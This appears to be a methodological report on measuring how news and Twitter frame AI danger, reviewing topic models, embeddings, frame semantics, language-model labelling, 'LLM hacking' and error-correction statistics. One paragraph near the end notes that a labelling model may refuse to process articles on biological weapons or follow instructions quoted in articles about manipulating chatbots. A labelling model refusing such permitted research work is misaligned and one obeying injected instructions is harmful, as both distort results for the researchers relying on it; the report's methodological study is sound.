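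| Some of the topic's top words | Articles about harm from AI, out of 20 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| google, human, model, system | 18 | Kept |
| trump, president, tiktok, election | 11 | Kept |
| student, school, fund, university | 5 | Kept |
| china, chinese, beijing, country | 3 | Removed |
| analyst, market, share, expect | 0 | Removed |

Nobody could have guessed from the words alone that the elections topic would pass and the China topic would fail. But the threshold of five articles was lenient. Three-quarters of the most typical articles in the schools topic did not discuss harm from AI, and that share may well be higher among the less typical ones. For a study of framing, it would be safer to remove individual irrelevant articles, and to read a random sample from each year as well as the most typical articles.

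A label can mislead even after such a check. Shen matched the 14 remaining topics to types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers, by comparing the meaning of each topic's top 50 words with the catalogue's definitions. This matching assigned the topic about schools entirely to "malicious actors and misuse". The "misinformation" series comes from a single topic, elections, and only 36 percent of that topic's weight went to misinformation. The series peaked around events such as the EU AI Act, American executive orders and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. Shen recognises this and interprets the series as a sign of how clear AI policy has become, but someone who saw only its name on the chart would think it tracked fake news.

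There is no separate series for coverage of extinction. One title that passed the reading test is about a "Godfather of AI" who remains worried about human extinction, but the category for the safety and failures of AI systems received no weight from any topic. The topic whose top words include "human", "model" and "chatgpt" was assigned to misuse and privacy instead.

Each daily figure is also a sum of topic shares over all the articles published that day, so it rises when the newspaper prints more about AI risk, even if the balance of topics stays the same. It therefore measures attention more than prevalence.

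### Word embeddings and discourse atoms

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which software learns from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Real vectors often have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let "doomsday" be (4, 3), "extinction" (3, 4) and "vacuum" (3, −4). Researchers usually compare vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

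similarity = (product of first numbers + product of second numbers) / (length of one vector × length of the other)

Each of these vectors has length 5, so "doomsday" and "extinction" score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, while "doomsday" and "vacuum" score (12 − 12)/25 = 0. With these scores, a researcher can start from "extinction" and find related words that no one had listed. But opposites often occur in similar contexts, which is a drawback for studying framing. "Safe" and "dangerous" can have similar vectors because people use both to describe the same machines.

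Anthis and colleagues used embeddings to find "discourse atoms", a limited set of vectors that can be combined to approximate the vector of every word. The vector for "wipe out", for instance, might be roughly 0.8 times an atom about catastrophe plus 0.3 times an atom about machines. The researchers summarise each atom by its nearest words, then choose a label. They report that the method can produce 100 or 200 coherent topics.

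Their newspaper corpus, which ends on 30 June 2024, began with 530,445 articles. Removing very short or badly garbled texts left 371,312. Because a newspaper article often covers several subjects, they analysed only the text within two sentences of a search term, which cut the average article from 789 words to 84. Models built on whole articles gave similar results with fewer topics specific to AI, so the windows seem to have worked. But if a columnist introduces "artificial intelligence" at the top and predicts disaster from "these machines" ten sentences later, the windows would miss the prediction.

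The Twitter corpus contains 1,391,195 posts averaging 24 words and ends on 20 April 2023. For both corpora, the published search terms include "robot", "bot" and "big data" but neither "AI" on its own nor "ChatGPT". Searching for "robot" helps explain why the results include topics about robot vacuum cleaners, and the missing terms probably excluded many short posts from the months when ChatGPT was the main subject.

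These are some of the atoms closest to the subject of danger:

| Researchers' label | Corpus | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk | Twitter | take over, destroy, utopia, singularity, wipe out |
| Fear | Twitter | warned, fears, concerned about, declared, concerned |
| Risks | Newspapers | risks, risks associated, pitfalls, potential risks, potential |
| X-risk Campaigns | Newspapers | campaign to stop, our everyday, doomsday, originally appeared, autonomous weapons |

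"Utopia" sits beside "wipe out" in the first row, as expected from a method that groups words by context. The last label is doubtful. "Campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons" suggest the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes certain weapons and is not mainly about extinction, and "originally appeared" looks like part of a reprint notice. The researchers also read the texts most typical of each topic, so they may have had good reasons for the label that the five words don't show.

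Anthis and colleagues call these groups "atomic frames" and stress that they are only building blocks. An entrepreneur might combine the atom for graphics chips with the one for a fourth industrial revolution, while a critic might combine the graphics chips atom with "Fear". In Entman's terms, the combination would be the frame, and an atom alone is closer to a topic.

The paper's appendix charts 36 of these atoms over time, all from the Twitter corpus. The researchers picked them for general interest. For each atom, they measured the relative frequency of up to 50 associated words. These were the 25 nearest words that occur more than 100 times in the corpus and the 25 nearest that occur more than 1,000 times. This is a dictionary count in which software chooses the dictionary, so it has the same trouble with jokes and rebuttals as any word count. Every series stops in April 2023, when the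 Twitter corpus ends, less than five months after ChatGPT's release and almost six weeks before the statement on extinction. The newspaper corpus continues for another 14 months, but the appendix has no matching chart for it. The charts therefore can't show whether alarm grew or faded after the spring of 2023.

### Slowing down or speeding up AI

This project comes closest to a dispute between frames in its interviews. The researchers interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, including 13 who took part both times. They used topics from early versions of the models as prompts. One of the three main debates they identified is whether to slow down or speed up AI development.

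People who engaged with moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks. Several wanted regulators to step in, and one researcher was "very disappointed with the regulators" in 2023. Others thought ethics was settled or somebody else's job. A software engineer said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely", a reaction that researchers could not detect in a corpus of articles.

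The cautious side of that debate is too broad for this codebook. It includes support for European-style regulation, which would usually be coded as pragmatic, and support for slowing the technology down, which could be coded as alarmed. Anthis and colleagues also don't report how many people were on each side. They recruited participants from LinkedIn events and describe the work as exploratory, so the interviews are useful for learning which arguments exist and what a codebook should cover, but not for estimating how common each position is.

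### Frame semantics

Linguists use "frame" in another sense, to mean a type of situation with standard roles that particular words evoke. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", "warning" evokes the frame Warning, "artists" fills the role of Speaker, and the use of AI-generated images is the Topic. The FrameNet database lists such frames, and software trained on it can mark them in new text. Unlike a topic model, this software can distinguish "experts warned ministers" from "ministers warned experts".

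Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, applied the method to 5,846 articles from 18 popular, free English-language news sites based in the United States, Britain and India. The articles date from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The software marked 420,155 frames in 49,120 sentences about AI.

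| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Danger-related frames, as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Statement frames, as a share of all frames | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Leadership frames, as a share of all frames | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Articles that mention artificial general intelligence | 1.9% | 1.9% |

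Attention rose just over sixfold. The monthly averages don't support the tenfold rise reported in the paper's abstract. The mix of outlets also changed, since only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles date from before the launch. The team found the articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages, so some of the growth could come from this collection method.

Danger-related frames became more common after the launch, but by less than the share of articles suggests. Going by the published counts, the average article contained about 62 marked frames before the launch and 73 after it. If danger-related frames were scattered at random, this increase alone would raise the share of articles with at least one of them from 37.7 to about 43 percent. Danger-related frames as a share of all frames, a measure that doesn't depend on how many frames each article contains, rose by about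 a quarter. Warning, whose share tripled, and Risky situation, whose share nearly doubled, account for roughly four-fifths of that rise. Because "safe" is among the words that evoke Risky situation, some of the sentences counted under that frame may be reassuring.

Two annotators read 200 danger-related sentences from each period to check how often AI was the source of the danger. One annotator put the share at 35 percent before the launch and 64 percent afterwards, and the other put it at 31 and 67.5 percent. Many of the remaining sentences described AI as protecting people from some other danger. Because the share presenting AI as the danger roughly doubled, the automatic count of danger-related frames understates the trend. Multiplying the increase in this share by the increase in the count gives a rough estimate that frames presenting AI as the danger became 2.3 to 2.7 times as common,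 compared with 1.2 times for danger-related frames in general.

Ryazanov and colleagues describe the new coverage as more "alarmist", but their evidence supports a weaker claim. A sentence about students cheating with chatbots also counts as presenting AI as a source of danger, and the annotators didn't record whether anyone called for urgent action. Much of the growth came from specific abuses such as fraud, though vague threats from AI also roughly doubled as a share of the danger-related sentences. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, took up the same small share of articles as before, so the shift doesn't seem to have come mainly from talk of superhuman machines. The corpus ends on 31 May 2023, so it misses nearly all the coverage of the extinction statement.

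The paper also concludes that experts and leaders came to play a bigger part in the discussion, based on the growth of the Statement frame, which words like "said" and "reported" evoke, and the Leadership frame, which titles like "CEO" evoke. The researchers did not check who the sources were. A reporter can name a chief executive without quoting anyone, and after the launch chatbots often filled the role of Speaker, as in "the AI said". Listing the Speakers in the Warning frame, which the software already marks, would show more directly who raised the alarm.

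### Words whose meaning moves

All these methods assume that a word means much the same throughout the corpus. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the meaning of "AI" changed within a year. In mid-2022 it often referred to image generators, and by early 2023 it also referred to text generators. The researchers think the word's meaning broadened rather than becoming another name for chatbots.

Such changes can produce odd trends. The share of sentences that describe AI in human terms fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent after ChatGPT's launch, which is surprising because people talk to ChatGPT. One reason is that more than a fifth of the earlier sentences came from one type of celebrity story, which showed what "AI thinks" a famous person will look like in old age, and those stories later became less common.

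The labelling software can also mislabel new uses of words. It often labelled "AI programs", meaning software, as research programmes. The frequency of that label changed significantly after the launch, and anyone who had not read the sentences could have reported a decline in AI research projects.

Embeddings can also hide such changes. A model trained on all the texts from 2018 to 2024 gives each word one vector, so the vector for "bot" blends its use for fake social media accounts with its use for helpful assistants. Researchers can train a separate model for each year and compare the words nearest to "bot" in each. They can't directly compare the vectors, because every training run orients its space differently. They can align the spaces first, but this relies on most words having kept their meaning. For the few terms that matter most to a study of AI danger, such as "agent", "safety"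 and "AI" itself, reading 50 random uses from each year is slower but easier to trust.

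## Labelling frames with language models

A language model can read a whole article and follow written instructions, so it can attempt distinctions that word counts and topic models can't make, such as whether a columnist fears extinction or mocks people who do. The researcher puts the codebook into a prompt, which is the set of instructions sent with each text, and the model returns labels. This takes far less time than hand coding, but most of the work is checking the labels, because wrong ones look just like right ones.

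### From codebook to labels

1. The researcher writes the prompt. It contains the definitions, the order in which to apply them, some hard cases with their correct labels, and the exact form of the answer. For the codebook described earlier, the model would list each danger, each voice and its label, and copy out the sentence that justifies the label. A simple program can then confirm that the sentence really occurs in the article.
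2. The researcher tries the prompt on a development sample of perhaps 300 hand-coded texts, reads the disagreements and revises the prompt or the codebook.
3. The researcher freezes the model version, prompt and settings before looking at any trend.
4. The model labels the corpus in random order. If the company running the model changes it halfway through, the damage is then spread over all years instead of falling on the most recent.
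5. The researcher compares the labels with a second hand-coded sample, which nobody used while revising the prompt. Otherwise the score will be too high, because a prompt that has been through twenty revisions partly fits the quirks of the texts it was revised on.

*Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes a similar sequence for political science, with an early round of tests that need no hand-coded labels, such as checking whether the model returns only labels defined in the codebook.

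As with word counts, the researcher has to do the last step separately for each period and each type of outlet. Suppose 20 percent of articles are alarmed in both 2022 and 2026, and the model finds 90 percent of them each year. It also wrongly marks some of the other articles as alarmed: 5 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2026, when more writers are quoting warnings to rebut them. The measured share rises from 22 to 30 percent, although the true share hasn't changed. The model's average accuracy over the two years is 90 percent, which would reassure most readers even though the measured trend is false.

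Checking the model's labels separately for each year and type of outlet takes a lot of reading. If coders read 100 articles that the model labelled alarmed and find that 80 are, the margin of error on that 80 percent is about 8 points either way. Reading 100 articles for each of three types of outlet in each of eight years means reading 2,400 in total.

### Do models follow the codebook?

The best case for using models comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Thirteen models and three doctoral students applied the same codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models tended to disagree with each other on the same texts as the students did, and a clearer codebook raised agreement among all annotators. The paper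 therefore suggests running several models and sending people the texts on which the models disagree.

That is a good way to find ambiguous rules, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, such as taking a deadpan joke for a warning. The test was also easier than frame coding. Each task had only two possible labels, and the students weren't allowed to discuss hard cases, which probably lowered the human agreement that the models had to match.

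*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026), a study of political event coding, tested four open-source models with two kinds of prompt. One gave only the names of the labels, and the other added clear definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. The fuller prompts raised the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.457 to 0.633. But reversing the order of the entries in the fuller codebook changed 21.2 percent of the labels in a subset of 312 examples, even though every definition stayed the same.

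A model may also get the right answer without using the definitions. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shuffling the definitions among the labels, so that "march" might carry the definition of "rally". On reports of American protests, Mistral-7B, a small model, followed the new definition in 11 percent of cases and kept to the original label in 56 percent. On party manifestos, with 49 labels, it followed the new definition in 3 percent.

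The test is somewhat unfair, since a sensible human coder might also assume a swapped definition was a misprint. Mistral-7B is also a very weak model by the standards of late 2026. Still, the result matters for labels like "dismissive" and "pragmatic", whose everyday meanings differ from the codebook's. For example, a model might skip the rule that calling a danger a distraction counts as dismissive. A researcher can test for this by renaming the labels A, B and C and counting how many answers change.

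### Training a smaller classifier instead

The older alternative is to hand-code a few thousand texts and train a smaller model to reproduce the labels. The researcher can save the classifier, run it cheaply on millions of texts and get the same labels years later. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) adds that trained classifiers leave less room for manipulation, because rewording a prompt in effect creates a new classifier with no extra work.

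Rare frames are the main difficulty in training a classifier. If 2 percent of texts are dismissive about extinction, 3,000 randomly chosen texts contain only about 60 examples. The training texts also contain no examples of arguments that first appeared later. And if the researcher changes a coding rule, people have to recode the examples, whereas changing a language model's prompt takes a minute.

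Training a language model on hand-coded texts doesn't make it follow the codebook's definitions. Mishra and colleagues trained two models on each of three datasets, and accuracy on the usual test improved. But when they shuffled the definitions, the trained models kept to the original labels more often than before training in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The models had learned the original coders' habits, which is fine only as long as the codebook stays the same.

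A compromise is to put the most similar hand-coded texts into the prompt as examples. This raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.40 to 0.55 on manifestos and from 0.55 to 0.77 on reports of political violence in Pakistan. But a simpler method, which gives each text the most common label among the hand-coded texts most similar to it, achieved 74 to 93 percent of that improvement without a language model. It is worth running first as a benchmark.

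Prompting is the better choice for a one-off study with a complicated codebook. For a series updated over many years, a trained classifier or a downloadable language model is easier to defend because nobody else can alter it.

### Two studies of AI risk in the news

Two studies by the same team come closest to using language models to label frames of AI danger. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, January 2025) covered 27 countries, and the six-country study discussed earlier followed in July. Both used English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised each negative effect in one sentence, and assigned each summary to a risk category.

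| | 27 countries | Six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with full text | 42,853 | 31,252 |
| Articles with a negative effect | 16,312 | 12,385 |
| Negative effects | 47,731 | 36,793 |
| Risk categories | AIR taxonomy, extended | MIT AI Risk Repository |
| Hand-coded effects | 1,060 | 300 |
| F1, averaged over categories | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Separate category for existential risk | Yes | No |

All six countries are among the 27, so the two corpora must overlap heavily, and the second study isn't independent confirmation of the first.

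The AIR taxonomy comes from government and company policies. It had no category for existential risk, so the researchers added one, along with 15 others, and grouped everything into 12 broad categories. GPT-4o was poor at several of these. The team therefore reported only the six for which the model found at least 70 percent of the hand-coded cases:

| Risk category | Share of articles with a negative effect |
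|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | 14.2% |
| Content safety | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranks fifth of six categories, but that rank depends on which categories the team dropped. In the hand-coded sample, which includes all 12, it ranks eighth with 38 cases, just ahead of content safety with 37. The 7.2 percent also has a narrow denominator, and existential risk accounts for only about 2.8 percent of all the AI articles with full text.

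Even that is probably a little high. GPT-4o found 95 percent of the existential cases in the hand-coded sample, but only 75 percent of the cases it labelled existential were correct, so it flagged roughly 48 cases when there were 38 real ones. It also recognised only about five of the 97 summaries that described no harm. Most of the others presumably inflated the count for one risk category or another.

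The prompt printed in the appendix mistakenly gives the label "existential_threats" a definition about unequal access to AI, which belongs to a different category. If GPT-4o received the prompt in that form, it found nearly all the existential cases by using the label's name and ignoring the definition. This did no harm here because the name was right, but Mishra and colleagues warn about this behaviour.

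The six-country study used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier taxonomies into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. GPT-4o scored much higher with these domains, between 0.76 and 1.00 on each. Both studies used the same model, so much of the improvement probably comes from having fewer, broader categories.

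Because the categories are so broad, existential risk can't be ranked. Some of it falls under system safety, which has subcategories for AI that pursues its own goals and for dangerous capabilities. But system safety also includes unreliable software and opaque decisions, while mass killing with AI-designed weapons is classed as misuse. About 20 percent of the American articles mention a system safety risk, but that figure doesn't show how many concern extinction and how many concern a chatbot's mistakes.

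For the American outlets, Allaham and colleagues compared coverage by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. These are the largest domains and one where the two sides hardly differ:

| Share of articles mentioning the risk | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.7% | 25.7% |
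| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination, but in the examples they complained of AI that was biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. On system safety, right-leaning outlets concentrated on catastrophe and loss of control, and left-leaning ones on weak safeguards. Allaham and colleagues give no separate American figure for extinction. Worldwide, the 27-country study found existential risk in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent from left-leaning ones.

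I would be cautious about generalising from these articles to "the right". Right-leaning outlets published about 460 of the American articles, and 430 of those came from just five websites, including Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. NewsBusters exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, so its 116 articles could account for some of the interest in biased AI.

Both studies show which dangers articles mention, but neither measures framing in the sense used here. An article that ridicules the idea that AI could end humanity may well be summarized as "AI could end humanity", so the ridicule is missing from the text the model categorizes. To label stance, the model needs the original text and the identity of the speaker.

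### When the choice of model decides the result

Good labels can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is statistically significant. They took 37 labelling tasks, including stance, ideology and framing, from 21 published datasets and had 18 models label the texts with several plausible prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A claim that articles became more alarmed in tone after a certain date also compares two groups of texts.

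For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels:

| | Llama-3.2-1B (very small) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 59% | 32% |
| Found the opposite difference | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 50% | 31% |

The overall risk is the average of the first row and the sum of the next two. For GPT-4o, that is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31. With ordinary choices and no bad intent, a good model fairly rarely produced a complete reversal, but it commonly produced some kind of wrong conclusion. The risk ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some models on ideology and framing, so it can be high for the kind of labelling this report covers.

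Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 68.3 percent of the real differences, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. In 94.4 percent of the cases where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced one.

There are two reasons to discount these figures somewhat. A result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as a wrong conclusion, and errors were most frequent near the threshold. The models are also old, and newer ones probably do better. The findings are compatible with the high agreement in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, because a model can agree with people on most texts and still distort a comparison if its errors fall mainly in one of the two groups, as in the 2022 and 2026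 example above.

Several popular safeguards did little to reduce the risk. It was no lower for tasks on which human coders agreed well. High accuracy helped on average, but one task had an F1 of 0.93 and a 50 percent risk. More detailed prompts made almost no difference after controlling for accuracy. Using a hand-coded sample to choose the best model for each task cut the risk by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

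Human labels helped most. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, the researchers found false differences about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 38 percent when they used uncorrected model labels. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20 percent. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also controlled false differences, but caused the researchers to miss many more real ones.

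Some studies may not need a model. If 1,000 hand-coded articles are spread evenly over eight years and 40 percent of them are alarmed, the estimate for each year has a margin of error of about 9 points. That is precise enough to detect a large swing between two years, but far too imprecise for monthly figures or rare frames.

### Problems peculiar to AI danger

A model that labels articles about AI was trained on a great deal of text about AI, and its developer may have trained it to discuss AI risk in a particular way. It might treat talk of extinction as reasonable and label a lurid column "pragmatic", or treat it as fringe and label a sober warning "alarmed". Some of the articles may also concern the company that made the model. None of the experiments above measures how much this affects labels for AI risk, but a researcher can rewrite some articles so that the same claims, evidence and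 proposed remedy concern a pesticide, then check whether the stance labels change. Another test is to swap the names of AI companies. Using models from several developers also helps, although they may share a bias.

What a model learned about famous events in training may also affect its labels. For example, it may label an article about the 2023 statement on extinction based on later writing about the statement. It can't do this for events after its training ended, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation post if the model dates from early 2026. The model would then label old articles with hindsight and new ones without it, which could create a false trend. To check for this, the researcher can remove names and dates from a sample of articles and have the model label them again. If the labels change more often for old articles than for new ones, the model's knowledge of the events is a likely cause.

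A language model may fail to label some texts about AI danger. It may refuse to process an article about biological weapons because the article resembles a dangerous request, or it may follow instructions quoted in an article about manipulating chatbots. If the researcher drops these texts, coverage of misuse will look rarer than it is.

Finally, companies update and retire models. A project that labels each month's news as it appears may use three versions in two years, and a jump in measured alarm may coincide with a change of version. Using a dated version, as the six-country study did with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, keeps the model fixed until the company withdraws it. The researcher should then relabel the whole corpus with the new model and repeat the checks against the hand-coded sample. If that costs too much, the researcher should at least relabel a random sample from every year, so that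 both versions have labelled the same texts.

### What a paper should disclose

Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every model and prompt tested, fixing the choices in advance, and releasing the labels and code. For a study of AI risk framing, a reader needs the following:

- The exact model version, its settings and the dates on which it labelled the texts.
- The full prompt that produced the labels. The appendix of the six-country study prints the 32-category prompt from the earlier study, although the text describes labelling with the MIT categories.
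- The codebook, who did the hand coding, and their agreement on each frame.
- How the researchers drew the development and test samples, and whether anyone saw the test sample before the prompt was final.
- Precision and recall for each frame, by period and type of outlet, with the number of texts behind each figure.
- Every model and prompt the researchers tried, with the trend that each produced. Piper and Pearman, for instance, randomised their prompts.
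- The number of refusals and unusable answers for each danger and year.
- The results with neutral label names, and with names and dates removed.
- Any change of model during the project, and how the old and new labels compare on the same texts.
- The trend before and after any statistical correction.
- The human and model labels for each article, with links where copyright prevents sharing the text.

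## Correcting labelling errors and estimating the trend

Researchers often measure how accurate their labels are and then analyse the labels as if they were perfect. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed 48 studies that used trained classifiers on text. Of these, 85 percent reported a measure such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results. In one of their examples, a classifier for toxic comments was 92 percent accurate, but its labels showed a link between toxicity and the number of likes that did not appear when humans labelled the same comments.

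### From the observed share to the true share

Correcting a share takes two error rates. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of alarmed articles that the software labels alarmed. Specificity is the share of all other articles that it correctly labels as not alarmed. The articles labelled alarmed are a mixture of real finds and false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

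Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and is common in medicine, where it turns the results of an imperfect test into an estimate of how many people have a disease. Here is what software with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would report:

| True share | Real finds | False alarms | Observed share |
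|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 4.95% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 4% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| 40% | 32% | 3% | 35% |

An observed share of 8.75 percent therefore means a true share of (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5 percent, and an observed share of 12.5 percent means a true share of 10 percent. The true share doubled, but the observed share rose by only 43 percent. As long as the error rates stay the same, the observed trend is flatter than the true one, because each percentage point of change in the true share changes the observed share by only sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.75 percentage points.

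The first row shows why rare frames are hard to measure. When 1 percent of articles are alarmed, 86 percent of those the software labels alarmed are mislabelled. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false positives dominate the error for rare categories, so better sensitivity helps little. If the observed share falls below 5 percent, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to comparisons of scientific peer reviews, set such results to zero. In a framing study, such a zero would mean that the frame is too rare for the software to measure, not that nobody used it.

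### When the error rates change

If the true share stays at 5 percent but specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.92, the observed share rises from 8.75 to 11.6 percent (4 percentage points from true positives and 7.6 from false positives).

Correcting the new figure with the old error rates gives (0.116 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 8.8 percent. The corrected series then rises by 3.8 points, from 5 to 8.8 percent, while the uncorrected series rises by 2.85 points. The correction makes the false trend larger because dividing by 0.75 also magnifies the new errors. With the new specificity, the formula gives 0.036 / 0.72 = 5 percent, the correct value.

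This happens with real data too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to grade other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying the same error rates to both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. Fiedler recommends estimating sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each group and checking whether the difference between groups could be zero, though passing that check doesn't prove that sharing the rates is safe.

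Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, found the same problem when they compared how often news articles and party manifestos appealed to values such as security. Correcting both genres with shared error rates inflated some differences up to 3.9-fold. They also compared texts originally written in nine languages. When they corrected each language's estimate with its own hand-labelled documents, they found 86 percent of the significant differences, compared with 49 percent for plain counts. Their classifier was weak, with an average F1 of 0.284, so a good language model should cause smaller distortions. But it is still better to correct each year's estimate with hand-labelled documents from that year, as they did for each language.

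With a sample for each period, a researcher can also work out how much of an observed rise comes from the software. Suppose the true share goes from 5 to 10 percent while specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.92. The observed share goes from 8.75 to 15.2 percent, a rise of 6.45 points, which splits as follows:

- Change in the true share × average of (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 5 × 0.735 = 3.7 points.
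- Change in the false alarm rate × average share of articles that are not alarmed = 3 × 0.925 = 2.8 points.

More than two-fifths of the rise is therefore an artefact. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) similarly splits changes in a classifier's accuracy into worse performance on each category and a changed mix of categories.

A simpler check is to look at when the errors occur. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how English speakers have used the verb "consider" since the 1820s, found 14 errors in one labelling task, spread over ten decades with no sign of clustering. This is reassuring, but 14 errors are too few to rule out moderate drift in the error rate. Human standards can also drift, so coders should receive articles from all years in random order, with dates removed where possible.

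### Design-based supervised learning

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the software is equally likely to mislabel any alarmed article, and equally likely to mislabel any other article, or at least that the hand-coded sample captures the average. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a method that needs no assumption about the errors. It relies instead on the researcher choosing articles for hand coding at random, with known probabilities. In its simplest form, design-based supervised learning gives every article this value:

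corrected value = model label + (1 if hand-coded, else 0) / sampling probability × (human label − model label)

Labels are 1 for alarmed and 0 for not alarmed. For example, suppose the model labels 1,200 of 10,000 articles, or 12 percent, as alarmed. Coders read 500 of the 10,000 chosen at random, so the sampling probability is 0.05 and each hand-coded article represents 20 articles. They find that the model wrongly labelled 20 of the 500 as alarmed and missed 5 alarmed articles.

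| Article | Number | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Not hand-coded | 9,500 | Model label (0 or 1) |
| Hand-coded, model right | 475 | Model label (0 or 1) |
| Hand-coded, false alarm | 20 | 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19 |
| Hand-coded, missed | 5 | 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20 |

Only the average matters, so it is not a problem that a value of −19 makes no sense as a description of one article. The corrections add up to 20 × (5 − 20) = −300, so the estimate is (1,200 − 300) / 10,000 = 9 percent. Equivalently, the mean correction in the sample is −15/500, or −3 percentage points, which lowers the uncorrected 12 percent to 9 percent.

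The margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the true share is probably between 7 and 11 percent. Hand coding alone would give a margin of about 2.5 points. The model's labels narrow the margin by showing when the hand-coded sample is unrepresentative. If the model labelled 70 of the 500 articles alarmed, when its overall rate implies 60, the coders would probably find too many alarmed articles as well. Subtracting that excess makes the estimate about as precise as hand-coding 750 articles would.

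Sampling probabilities can differ between articles, as long as the researcher records them and none is zero. Coding 250 of the articles that the model labelled alarmed and 250 of the rest would cut the margin of error to about 1.4 points. Each error in the second group then represents about 35 articles, so the coders should take particular care there. Picking interesting or typical articles to code would invalidate the method, because the sampling probabilities would be unknown.

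Egami and colleagues' full version replaces the model label in the formula with a prediction of the human label, based on the model label and other facts about the text. They tested it by estimating how common various categories were, with only 100 hand-coded texts per task. In the misinformation task, a language model labelled 77.6 percent of texts correctly, and the share of misinformation estimated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9 percentage points. Fewer than 1 percent of the uncorrected 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true share, compared with 96 percent of the corrected ones.

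If a study spreads a sample of 500 articles evenly over eight years to measure change, it has about 62 articles a year, and the margin of error for each year grows to nearly 6 points. Fitting a straight line to the corrected values for all eight years estimates the trend with a margin of about 0.9 points a year. The study could therefore detect a steady rise of 1 point a year, but not a difference of less than about 8 points between one year and the next.

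### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, arrived at a closely related method. For a simple share and a random sample, it gives the same answer as the example above:

estimate = model share − average of (model label − human label) in the hand-coded sample

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (model label − human label) / hand-coded articles + variance of model labels / all articles)

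With the figures above, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0491/500 + 0.1056/10,000), or 2.0 percentage points. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) groups both methods in a family that predicts the human label and then corrects the prediction using hand codes from a random sample.

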